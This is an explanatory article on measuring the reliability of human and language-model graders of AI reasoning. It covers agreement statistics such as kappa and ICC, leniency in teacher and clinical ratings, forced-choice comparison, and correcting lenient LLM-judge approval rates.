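# How reliably people and models grade the quality of AI reasoning

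## What it means for a grade to be reliable

Grading AI reasoning means scoring the arguments, proofs, plans and explanations that language models produce. A program can grade some tasks, such as arithmetic, by comparing the model's result with an answer key. Much reasoning, such as a philosophical argument or a research proposal, has no answer key, so a person or another language model has to read and judge it. Machine learning papers usually call a model used this way an "LLM judge" (LLM stands for "large language model").

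In measurement science, "reliable" has a narrow meaning. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on the evaluation of AI, equates it with consistency, so a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but not accurate. In ordinary speech, a reliable grade is one that people can act on, which requires much more than consistency.

### Where people use the grades

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or contests. When the tasks have no answer key, the benchmark score comes from grades. On the Arena leaderboard, people vote on models' answers, and the votes are used to calculate Elo ratings like those in chess. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the top four companies' ratings in March 2026 ranged from 1,503 for Anthropic to 1,481 for OpenAI. Under the Elo formula, that 22-point gap gives the higher-rated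 model an expected win rate of about 53%. The ratings alone don't show whether the models were nearly equal or the voters could not tell them apart.

Grades also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A model writes several answers to a task, a grader scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. If the grader gives a high score to a confident but invalid argument, training produces more arguments like it. Common training methods compare each score with the average for that task's answers, so the model learns nothing from a task if every answer gets the same score.

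Companies and outside reviewers treat ratings as evidence about risk as well. The nonprofit METR (2026), which evaluates advanced models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and concluded that the survey of model use cited there gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the size of the sample, the coarseness of the questions and the way the survey framed them. Model grades also decide what human overseers get to see. Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' activity a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

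Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, shows how much can depend on such grades. It gives the public an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. The scale comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, with none at AL5.

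*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned each task a level. There is no answer key for whether a task was really at AL4. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures from within the company.

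### Four questions about a grader

Discussions of grader models often treat four questions as one: whether the grader gives the same work the same score each time, whether it agrees with other graders, whether its scores are correct, and whether its scores distinguish strong work from weak. The answer to each can be yes when the answer to the next is no.

A reliable grader should at least give the same work the same grade each time, and some grader models don't. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gave three open-weight models the same grading tasks three times, with the same prompts and settings. It measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement. When the models judged whether a summary was faithful to its article, alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for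 Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. These models are well behind the best of 2026, and the tasks did not involve proofs or arguments, so the results show that the problem exists but not how large it is today.

A developer can make a model's verdicts consistent by turning off the random sampling it uses to pick words, but this does not make them more accurate. In the same experiment, Qwen 3's accuracy on the summaries, with both classes weighted equally, was 79.2% without sampling, 79.4% for an average single run with sampling, and 80.6% for a majority vote over three runs.

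Two graders can each be consistent and still disagree, for example if one marks down every unstated assumption and the other lets them pass. Examination boards train their markers to narrow such differences. Agreement between graders also does not show that they are right. Two grader models trained on similar text may both mistake a fluent proof with a missing step for a complete one. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that reliability analysis does not detect this kind of systematic bias. A grader that always favours the answer it reads first will repeat its error on every run, and a second grader with the same habit will make the same error.

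To test a grader against the truth, researchers need reference labels, which are verdicts they treat as correct. Occasionally these labels come from something other than a grader's judgment. In a study of its coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic had a model sort work sessions by type and then compared the labels with automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code did show changes to code. This is only a partial check, because it doesn't measure how many code-changing sessions the model had labelled as something else. No such record exists for the quality of reasoning, so the reference label is usually the settled verdict of experts.

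### Measuring agreement on a verdict

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It is easy to understand and can be badly misleading. Haldar and Hockenmaier take the case of two graders who each use one of two labels 95% of the time. Even if they hand out the labels at random, they will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, takes out the share that chance would produce:

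κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. Kappa is 1 when two graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose experts label 70 of 100 solutions as sound and 30 as flawed, and a grader approves all 100. The grader matches the experts on the 70 sound solutions, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.70. Chance agreement is 1.00 × 0.70 + 0.00 × 0.30, which is also 0.70, so kappa is 0. Reporting only the 70% agreement could make the grader seem passable, even though it did not distinguish sound solutions from flawed ones.

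Two further numbers expose the fault. The true positive rate, q1, is the share of sound work that a grader accepts, and the true negative rate, q0, is the share of flawed work that it rejects; medical statistics has the names sensitivity and specificity for them. The grader that approves everything has a q1 of 100% and a q0 of 0%. Percentage agreement is an average of the two rates, weighted by the mix of sound and flawed work, and in this example very different graders can all arrive at 70%:

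| Grader | Accepts, of 70 sound | Accepts, of 30 flawed | Agreement | Kappa | q1 | q0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Errs equally in both directions | 49 | 9 | 70% | 0.36 | 70% | 70% |
| Severe | 40 | 0 | 70% | 0.44 | 57% | 100% |

The practical difference appears when these graders have to compare two models, one of which reasons soundly 90% of the time and the other 50%. If a grader's error rates are the same for both models, then

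observed gap in pass rates = true gap × (q1 + q0 − 1)

The grader that approves everything gives both models 100%. The one that errs equally in both directions gives them 66% and 50%. The severe grader separates the models best, even though its scores of 51% and 29% are much too low. A grader can therefore distinguish well between models while scoring them inaccurately. Inaccurate scores are easier to fix than poor discrimination, because analysts who know q1 and q0 can correct a biased grader's scores unless the two rates add up to exactly 100%.

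Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how much of the work is sound. A grader with q1 and q0 both at 90% has a kappa of 0.80 if half the work is sound, but only 0.43 if 95% of it is. A kappa from one collection of answers is therefore a poor guide to how the grader will do on another. q1 and q0 carry over better, provided the flaws are about equally hard to spot.

The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's index. February's figure of less than 1% limits how often the rating process could have mistaken lower-level work for AL4 that month. If the error rate was the same in August, such mistakes could account for only about one of that month's 26 percentage points. But the rate may have been higher in August, when more than 64% of the work was at AL3, just below the cutoff, because graders err most often on close cases. If February had fewer close cases, its low figure shows little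 about how well the grader handles them. People who knew the tasks could provide reference labels for a sample from each month to test whether the error rate changed.

### Measuring agreement on a scale

Many graders give marks instead of verdicts, and exact agreement is then too blunt, because a difference of one mark counts the same as a difference of six. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the pieces of work:

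ICC = σ²(work) / [σ²(work) + σ²(grader) + σ²(error)]

Each σ² is a variance, a measure of spread. The grader term covers how much graders differ in leniency, and the error term covers the remaining variation. Some researchers leave out the grader term and so measure only consistency, so it is important to know which version a paper reports. Rank correlation ignores the size of the marks and measures only how closely two graders agree on the order of the work. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation.

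If one grader marks five proofs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 7, and another marks the same proofs 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, their exact agreement is 0%. Their rank correlation is 1, and so is the consistency version of the intraclass correlation, which ignores the constant two-point gap. The absolute-agreement version, which counts the gap, is 0.56. Either grader can be used to choose the best proof, but the choice of grader matters when the pass mark is 5, because the first grader passes one proof and the second passes three.

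Stanford AIMS Lab extends the same division of variance to tests in which several graders score several models on several tasks. The variance then has seven sources: models, tasks, graders and each combination of them. The combination of grader and model matters most for fairness because it includes a grader's generosity towards one particular model, which correcting for the grader's general leniency does not remove.

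### Two kinds of ceiling

A ceiling effect occurs when scores bunch at the top of the scale and no longer show differences in quality. Stanford AIMS Lab calculates a test's reliability for a model of a given ability as 1 − 1/(I × σ²), where σ² is the spread of ability among the models, I is the sum of P(1 − P) over all tasks, and P is the model's chance of success on each task. With 100 equally hard tasks and a spread of 1, reliability is 0.96 for a model that succeeds half the time, 0.79 for one that succeeds 95% of the time, and about zero for one that succeeds 99% of the time. A test can therefore look reliable on average even if it is useless for comparing the best models.

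Easy tasks can also cause a ceiling in scores, even when the grading is sound. METR estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, and that its estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Harder tasks would narrow that interval, but they would not help with a ceiling caused by a lenient grader, because a grader that approves everything will also approve bad answers to hard questions.

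When a grader is tested against reference labels, the agreement ceiling is the highest agreement that any grader could reach, given the noise in those labels. If one label in ten is wrong at random, a perfect grader will agree with the labels only 90% of the time. The noise can be large. In a collection of summaries that Haldar and Hockenmaier used, the experts' agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.41 after their first round of marking and reached 0.71 only after a second. If the labellers make systematic errors, a grader that makes the same errors can agree with the labels more often than one that is right. A grader's correlation with the labels may also be low simply because all the work in the sample is of similar quality.

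### The answer and the reasoning

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. An answer key accepts this solution, but a grader of reasoning should reject it. Suppose that all 70 sound solutions among the 100 above end in the right answer, and so do 10 of the 30 flawed ones, through luck or errors that cancel out. If the answer key is used to grade reasoning, it accepts every sound solution (a q1 of 100%) but rejects only 20 of the 30 flawed ones (a q0 of 67%). It can also reject a sound argument because the pupil miscopied the final answer. A grader's accuracy on final answers therefore doesn't measure its accuracy on reasoning, and a published figure means little unless the reader knows whether the reference labels described answers or reasoning.

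The distinction affects what outsiders can conclude about AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also said the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. For messier work, the reference labels have to come from people who read the reasoning, and how well those people agree limits every test of a grader.

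## People rating people: schools, hospitals and expert peers

The people who supply reference labels can be poor graders. Schools, hospitals and employers have the longest record of this, because they routinely rate staff and trainees and often give nearly everyone a good rating.

### Teachers

Weisberg, Sexton and colleagues (2009) gathered teacher evaluation records from American school districts for *The Widget Effect*, a report by the education nonprofit The New Teacher Project. Five districts rated teachers either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and they gave more than 99% of tenured teachers the satisfactory rating. In five others with longer scales, more than 70% of tenured teachers received the top rating and another 24% the second-highest. Chicago, which had four grades, gave the lowest to 0.4% of teachers. Longer scales let principals separate good teachers from very good ones but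 hardly changed how many they rated unsatisfactory.

High ratings alone don't prove leniency, since the teachers may have been good. But in the four districts the researchers surveyed in depth, 81% of administrators said a tenured teacher in their school taught poorly. A review published by the National Education Policy Center questioned the report's sampling and survey response rates. That criticism casts more doubt on the survey percentages than on the ratings, which came from the districts' records.

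Almost every state then redesigned its evaluations. Kraft and Gilmour (2017), in *Revisiting The Widget Effect*, compiled ratings from 24 states that had made major reforms and found that most still rated less than 1% of teachers unsatisfactory. They also surveyed evaluators in a large urban district. In 2012–13, the evaluators estimated that 27.1% of the teachers in their schools were below proficient, but only 6.6% of teachers received such a rating (Brown University, *Even after reforms, few ineffective teachers are identified as ineffective, study finds*, 2017). Two years later, the figures were just over 19% and 6.3%.

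*Principals Are Loath to Give Teachers Bad Ratings* (Loewus, 2017) describes a study by Jason Grissom and Susanna Loeb in which 100 principals in Miami-Dade County rated their teachers twice, once in confidence for the researchers and once in the official evaluation. Teachers whom principals rated "very ineffective" in confidence were, on average, rated "effective" in the official evaluation. The official ratings therefore didn't reflect what principals privately thought of these teachers, but the comparison doesn't show how accurate those private opinions were.

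The official ratings still gave some information. Nearly all teachers got a 3 or a 4 out of 4, but the 3s tended to go to weaker teachers, who also had lower value-added scores (estimates of a teacher's effect on pupils' test results). A district could use the ratings to rank teachers roughly, but not to identify those below an acceptable standard. Ratings don't have to be this lenient. New Mexico placed about one teacher in four in its two lowest categories, although teachers fought the policy and the governor announced major changes to it.

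### Trainee doctors

Medical educators call the same problem "failure to fail". Scarff, Bearman and colleagues (2023), in *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments*, surveyed supervisors of trainee dermatologists in Australia, and 61 of 135 replied. Six of the 48 who answered the question (12.5%) admitted avoiding a deserved fail in the past year, and eight of 45 (18%) admitted inflating a score. Many supervisors may have had no failing trainee that year, so these percentages don't measure how often weak trainees were graded too leniently. The six who had avoided a fail reported more discomfort with assessment than the others (an average of 3.38 against 2.35 on a five-point scale), but six people are too few to establish much.

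Scarff and colleagues also cite a simulation by Friedman and colleagues in which the conditions were closer to those of a grader model. The assessors did not know the trainee they watched and did not have to deliver the result in person. Even so, 17.7% of the assessors passed a performance that experts considered clearly unsatisfactory, so the true negative rate (q0) for that performance was about 82%. Personal ties and fear of an awkward conversation therefore can't explain all leniency.

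### How much of a job rating comes from the rater

Leniency would do less damage if every rater were equally lenient, because the order of the people rated would stay the same. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, tested how far raters differ, using two sets of managers (2,350 and 2,142 people). Seven people rated each manager on three aspects of performance: two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and the manager. The researchers then divided the variance in the ratings by source:

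| Source of variance | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| The individual rater's tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance, overall and on each aspect | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

A small remainder came from the rater's position as boss or subordinate. The rater's tendencies show up when one rater's scores rise or fall together across all three aspects without a matching change in other raters' scores. A generally lenient boss produces this pattern, and so does a strict boss who likes the manager being rated. Correcting for general leniency would only help with the lenient boss.

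If the raters' tendencies are independent, averaging their ratings reduces the effect of those tendencies. On these figures, performance would account for about 65% to 70% of the variance in the average of seven independent ratings, compared with 21% to 25% for a single rating. Averaging does not reduce any leniency that all seven raters share.

Some of the variance that Scullen and colleagues attribute to raters may reflect real differences in what they observed, because each rater sees different parts of a manager's work. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* disputes the conclusion that the rater's position hardly matters, citing earlier research that found significant differences between bosses, peers and subordinates. Neither objection shows that a single rating measures performance well. The managers received these ratings for their own development, so high stakes are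 unlikely to be the main reason raters differed so much.

### Reputation and accuracy

An organisation that distrusts its ordinary raters may turn to the most highly regarded expert. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether reputation is a good guide to performance, using six workshops with a total of 123 experts in health, ecology and biosecurity. Participants briefly introduced themselves, then privately rated their own and one another's expertise from 0 to 10. Each then estimated the answers to five to ten factual questions in the field, discussed the group's estimates, and answered again.

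The participants agreed closely about who was expert. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.85, even though some groups consisted mostly of strangers who had heard only a one-minute introduction. Peer ratings also tended to follow years of experience, but they were much more weakly related to accuracy. Burgman and colleagues measured error, so a negative correlation means that better-regarded experts were closer to the truth. The correlations ran from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none was statistically significant.

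This is weaker evidence against reputation than it seems, because with 13 to 25 people in a group and so few questions, a correlation had to be large to reach significance. Five of the six correlations after discussion were negative, averaging about −0.2, which suggests that the better-regarded experts may have been slightly more accurate. A later study of 76 people who estimated quantities about the Great Barrier Reef, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, also found no clear difference in accuracy by title, age or type of employer. However, those who had published at least one report or paper gave ranges that better reflected their uncertainty.

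Burgman and colleagues report that the group's average estimate was about as good as, or better than, the best-regarded member's, with one slight exception. But their comparison favours the group, because it uses the group's estimates from after the discussion and the individual's from before it, and discussion improved accuracy in every workshop. The questions tested knowledge of facts, so the results do not show whether a well-regarded expert is good at finding the flaw in someone else's argument.

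### Why raters are lenient

One cause is that a low score means more work and risk for the rater than a high one. In a conference presentation of the same research, Gilmour and Kraft (2017) report that principals most often gave lack of time as the reason for avoiding low ratings. To justify one, a principal had to observe the teacher, document the problems and organise support, whereas a good rating required much less. Some principals also feared that they would lose a weak teacher and get a worse one. A grader model's instructions can create a similar imbalance. If the model must quote the faulty step to reject a proof but needs no evidence to approve one, it will approve a proof that it judges likely to be wrong but in which it cannot locate the error.

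Personal ties also discourage low ratings. A principal who rates a teacher poorly has to go on working with that teacher. Psychologists call the tendency to delay, soften or withhold bad news the "MUM effect" (keeping "mum about undesirable messages"). In medicine, *Failure to fail* (Rudland and Rennie, 2022) discusses a study in which junior staff gave fewer low evaluations than senior staff. A grader model has no colleague to offend, but it could still reproduce the habit because it learned from text in which people soften their criticism.

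If a rubric doesn't say what a failing performance looks like, raters have to set their own threshold, and they can lower it for a case they would rather pass. *Assessors’ Perspectives on the Failure to Fail Underperforming Nursing Students*, a review, quotes an assessor who did not know what the word "suitability" meant on the form. In *Exploring trainer and trainee emotional talk in narratives about workplace-based feedback processes*, a trainer passed a poorly prepared junior doctor, who was about to move on and wanted to be a surgeon, because "it wasn't a disaster". The trainer had lowered the standard from competent to not dangerous. A model told only to decide whether an argument is "good" has just as much room to set its own threshold.

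Often a wrong pass also has no consequence. Teachers complain about undeserved low ratings but not undeserved high ones, so raters mostly hear about the times they were too harsh. In the districts that *The Widget Effect* covered, ratings rarely affected pay, tenure or layoffs, so nobody had much reason to check the good ones. Developers can likewise miss a grader model's wrong passes if they investigate only the answers it rejects. They can also accidentally choose a lenient model if they compare models by percentage agreement on a test set of mostly sound answers.

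*The Widget Effect* recommended attaching stakes to ratings so that administrators would take them seriously. The Miami-Dade results suggest this can backfire, because principals were more lenient when a rating could affect a teacher's job and the teacher would see it. Re-examining a sample of passes works differently, because the rater then faces consequences for a wrong pass.

The halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression influences the scores on separate criteria. A rater who likes a confident, well-written argument may also give it high marks for logic without checking each step, so the separate scores reflect one opinion. An overly favourable impression makes scores too high, while a bad first impression lowers them. Language models are also susceptible. When a model scores several criteria in one response, the scores it has already written influence the later ones, so a high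 mark for clarity can raise the mark for validity. Scoring each criterion in a separate run removes that influence, but the argument's style can still affect every run.

### Choosing between two arguments

Besides training raters, another way to address leniency is to ask them which of two arguments is better instead of whether one argument is good. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on written reasoning from a project based at the University of Melbourne. Teams of 5 to 21 volunteers had 48 hours to solve problems with known answers, including syllogisms, probability questions and visual puzzles, and to explain their answers. They wrote 279 explanations of 17 problems, averaging 162 words each.

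The researchers recruited 218 novices through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each novice read a problem and two explanations, and had to pick the one that justified its answer better, with no option to call them equal. Three novices judged each pair. Six experts who had taught logic then judged pairs from nine of the problems, two experts to a pair. Neither group received any training.

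Novices chose the explanation with the more accurate answer 62.2% of the time and experts 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. On the nine problems that both groups judged, the figures were 66% and 76%. When two novices judged the same pair, they agreed 70.6% of the time, and two experts agreed 81.0% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, those rates correspond to kappas of about 0.41 and 0.62. Raters were quick, taking a median of about 9 seconds for novices and 14 for experts, because they had usually read the explanations in an earlier pair.

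Accuracy varied widely between problems, which the averages don't show. Novices were right 98% of the time on one visual puzzle but only 36% on a critical reasoning question, significantly worse than guessing. Experts scored only 44% on a probability problem about two groups of 100 people. In Group A 20% have a flying licence, and in Group B 60%. A person from one of the groups has no licence, so the chance that they belong to Group A is 80/(80 + 40), or 67%. Only 7% of the answers to this problem were correct. One team explained the correct answer in a few sentences. Another team's longer explanation looks more expert. It sets out Bayes' theorem in full but applies it to a person who does have a licence, and gets 25%.

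In scoring the raters, Marcoci and colleagues also assumed that better arguments accompany more accurate answers, and left out pairs whose answers were equally accurate. Their figures therefore don't show whether raters can tell a sound argument from a flawed one that reaches the same conclusion. Raters may have worked out the answer themselves and picked the explanation that agreed with it.

An explanation's length predicted its accuracy surprisingly well compared with raters' judgments. On the nine shared problems, accuracy had a correlation of 0.41 with how often experts preferred an explanation, 0.34 with how often novices did, and 0.27 with its word count. The researchers also trained a statistical model on 121 features of the text. It predicted the raters' choices fairly well for new explanations of familiar problems, but on unfamiliar problems it was at best about as good as word count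 at predicting accuracy.

Comparing every pair quickly becomes laborious, because n arguments make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Marcoci and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons with a binary search tree, which keeps the arguments in order. A rater compares a new argument with one near the middle of the ranking, then with one near the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until it has a place. With three raters for each comparison, 100 arguments take about 1,993 judgments, compared with 4,950 for judging every pair once. For 1,000 arguments, the figures are 29,897 and 499,500. By the same formula, the method saves judgments only with around 30 arguments or more, and the study had fewer than that for every problem.

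The method assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This held for 73.9% of triplets among novices and 90.4% among experts. One wrong choice can put an argument in the wrong half of the ranking, and no later comparison can correct it, so the tree needs several raters at each step. With three novices, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all three novices' judgments of every pair. With one novice, the correlation fell to 0.58. With one expert, the correlation with the experts' full ranking was 0.47.

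Forced choice prevents raters from approving every argument, because they must pick one argument in each pair over the other. General leniency does not affect the choice, since it favours both arguments equally, but a preference for long arguments or for one author's style can still bias it. Without a tie option, raters must guess when two arguments are equally good, which lowers agreement. Allowing ties would probably improve agreement, but a rater who wanted to avoid criticism could then call every pair equal.

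Forced choice can't show whether an argument is good enough. In a set of ten invalid proofs, one may win every comparison. An argument's share of wins also depends on the arguments it is compared with, so a sound argument that wins 80% of its comparisons in a weak set might win 20% in a strong one. To learn whether an argument is good enough, researchers can add examples of known quality and see which of them it beats, but an expert first has to judge those examples one at a time.

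## Model graders that accept most flawed answers

Many grader models accept flawed work as readily as the principals and clinical supervisors did. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models do this when grading feedback on students' computer programs.

### The programming feedback experiment

Each of 14 models corrected 366 faulty Python programs, which high-school students had written for 69 assignments, and wrote comments to help the students. The same models then graded every model's comments, including their own, as valid or invalid. There was no answer key, because many different comments on the same program can be valid. A grader had to work out what the student intended, what the code did, and whether the comment gave the right diagnosis and a working fix. The instructions were to find the student's mistakes first and to analyse each comment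 before giving a verdict.

Human experts provided reference labels for comments from six models. Labelling five models' comments took about 200 hours, and the labels for the sixth came from an earlier project. The experts counted a comment as invalid if it was wrong or described code the student had not written, but they accepted redundant comments as valid. By this standard, 86.5% of GPT-4's comments and 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's were valid. Across all six models, about 7.5% of comments were invalid.

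Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the newest models in the experiment, rejected the largest share of invalid comments (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of valid ones (83.8%).

A grader can accept most invalid comments and still agree with the experts on a high percentage of all comments. When 7.5% of comments are invalid, a grader that accepts 96% of valid comments (q1) and rejects 25% of invalid ones (q0) agrees with the experts about 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates give about 82% agreement, and a program that approved every comment would get 92.5%.

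### Other tasks and newer models

*OSReward* (2026) found similar leniency in models that graded whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. Many graders accepted almost every attempt, including failures. A smaller group, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, caught more failures but also rejected more successes. Every grader's most common error was accepting an unfinished task as complete.

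In *SLMJury* (2026), small models graded solutions to mathematics and general reasoning problems. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 60% to 65% of the three best graders' errors. That figure depends partly on how many of the solutions were wrong, so it is weaker evidence of leniency than a low q0. Grader models also tend to pass flawed proofs, which the next section covers.

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) estimated how often grader models accept an answer when they are unsure. The models marked answers to trivia questions against a list of correct answers. The researchers assumed that a grader judges some share of the answers accurately and marks each of the rest "correct" with a fixed probability. The estimated probability was 69% for GPT-4 and 99% for Llama 2 70B. It was below 50% for only one of the eight graders analyzed.

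Some grader models are too severe instead. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded answers to legal questions with the official answer in front of it. The published counts imply a q1 of 85% and a q0 of 97%. The grader rejected some correct answers because it judged them not specific enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that most of its grader models gave lower scores than people did on rating scales. Leniency is common, but the size and direction of graders' bias vary, so developers have to measure it for each task.

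### Majority votes and vetoes

Jain and colleagues tried to correct the leniency by combining the 14 graders' verdicts. A simple majority rule, which counted a comment as valid if at least eight graders approved it, had a q0 of only 19.2%. A majority vote reinforces whatever most voters do, and most graders approved invalid comments. If 14 graders each rejected 25% of invalid comments and their errors were independent, the majority rule would reject only about 4% of those comments.

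Missing verdicts made the majority rule worse. Graders gave no usable verdict in 9.7% of cases, often because they had misquoted the comment or its line number. Since a comment needed eight approvals, a missing verdict had the same effect as a rejection. When Jain and colleagues used the majority's approval rate to estimate how much of each model's feedback was valid, the largest error among the six labelled models was 14.8 percentage points. Repairing the data until only 3.5% of verdicts were missing reduced the largest error to 4.8 points.

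The minority veto rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 graders call it invalid. It raised q0 to 30.9%, with q1 at 95.5%, and reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. Missing verdicts had little effect because the rule counts only explicit rejections. Jain and colleagues used the expert labels to choose the threshold of four, so a developer without labels would not know where to set it.

The veto still caught less than a third of the invalid comments. If their errors were independent, 14 graders with a q1 of 96% and a q0 of 25% would do much better, catching about 48% of invalid comments and almost never rejecting a valid one. But the real graders tended to miss the same comments. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 graders, so no voting rule could have caught them.

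The veto's estimates were close to the truth mainly because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. When 92.5% of comments are valid, the veto wrongly rejects about 4.2% of all comments and wrongly accepts about 5.2%, so it overestimates the share of valid comments by one point. If only half of a model's comments were valid, and the veto misjudged valid and invalid comments at the same rates as before, it would approve 82% of them. The experiment did not test the veto on weak models, since all six labelled models were at least 86.5% accurate.

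### How leniency hides differences

A grader approves an answer either because the answer is sound and the grader accepts it, or because the answer is flawed and the grader misses the flaw. If θ is the share of a performer's answers that are sound, the approval rate p is

p = q1θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ) = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + (1 − q0)

The term 1 − q0 is the same for every performer, so it cancels when one approval rate is subtracted from another. The measured gap is therefore the true gap shrunk by the factor q0 + q1 − 1, as in the earlier comparison of three graders.

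With a q1 of 0.96 and a q0 of 0.25, the shrinkage factor is 0.21. A performer who is right 90% of the time gets an approval rate of 93.9%, and one who is right 50% of the time gets 85.5%, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 8.4. Approval rates can range only from 75%, for a performer who is always wrong, to 96%, for one who is always right.

With the lenient grader, smaller gaps become hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose one performer is right 90% of the time and another 85%. With a perfect grader, a gap of that size reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance with about 330 answers from each performer. With the lenient grader, it takes about 4,300 from each. Since a model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, a lenient grader can still rank performers if it grades enough of their work and makes errors at the same rate for each.

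Thakur and colleagues found that one of their graders, Mistral 7B, agreed poorly with people on individual answers but ranked nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The nine ranged from small Llama 2 models to GPT-4 Turbo, however, which made them easier to rank than models of similar ability.

If one performer's mistakes are harder to spot than another's, grading more answers doesn't correct the resulting bias. Suppose a grader accepts 96% of correct answers from both performers. It rejects 25% of the flawed answers from the performer who is right 90% of the time, but only 10% of those from the performer who is right 85% of the time. The weaker performer then has the higher approval rate, 95.1% compared with 93.9%. A larger sample would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

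### Correcting the approval rate

To recover the true rate from the approval rate, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (approval rate + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

For the lenient grader above, the formula corrects an approval rate of 89.7% to (0.897 + 0.25 − 1)/0.21, or 70%. If q0 is really 0.20, the result is 61%. A five-point error in q0 changes the result by nine points because the formula divides by a small number. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this denominator, known as Youden's J, is close to zero.

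The correction can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to check whether the items language models recommended were in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the estimate of q0 was based on only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Lee and colleagues therefore report a confidence interval with every corrected rate. They estimate q0 and q1 from a calibration set, which is a collection of answers that both people and the grader have judged. If the set contains m0 flawed and m1 sound answers, and the grader then scores n new ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

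[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

The three terms in the numerator represent uncertainty about the approval rate, q0 and q1. Lee and colleagues also adjust the estimates slightly to make the interval more accurate for small samples. Many published evaluations give no interval, and an interval based only on the number of graded answers includes just the first term.

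In the 70% example, suppose the grader has scored 10,000 answers and the calibration set has 100 flawed and 100 sound ones. The standard error is then about 9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval about 36 points wide. Scoring more answers would hardly narrow the interval, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. If the experts instead graded 200 of the performer's answers directly, the interval would be only about 13 points wide, so direct grading is a better use of the same effort when the grader is this lenient.

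Better graders can reverse that result. Lee and colleagues derive a condition that graders must meet before corrected model grading can have a lower variance than direct human grading with the same number of labels. If q0 and q1 are equal, both must be above about 85%. None of the seven grader models they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The comparison is for a single evaluation, but a developer who reuses one calibration set for many models needs fewer human labels per model.

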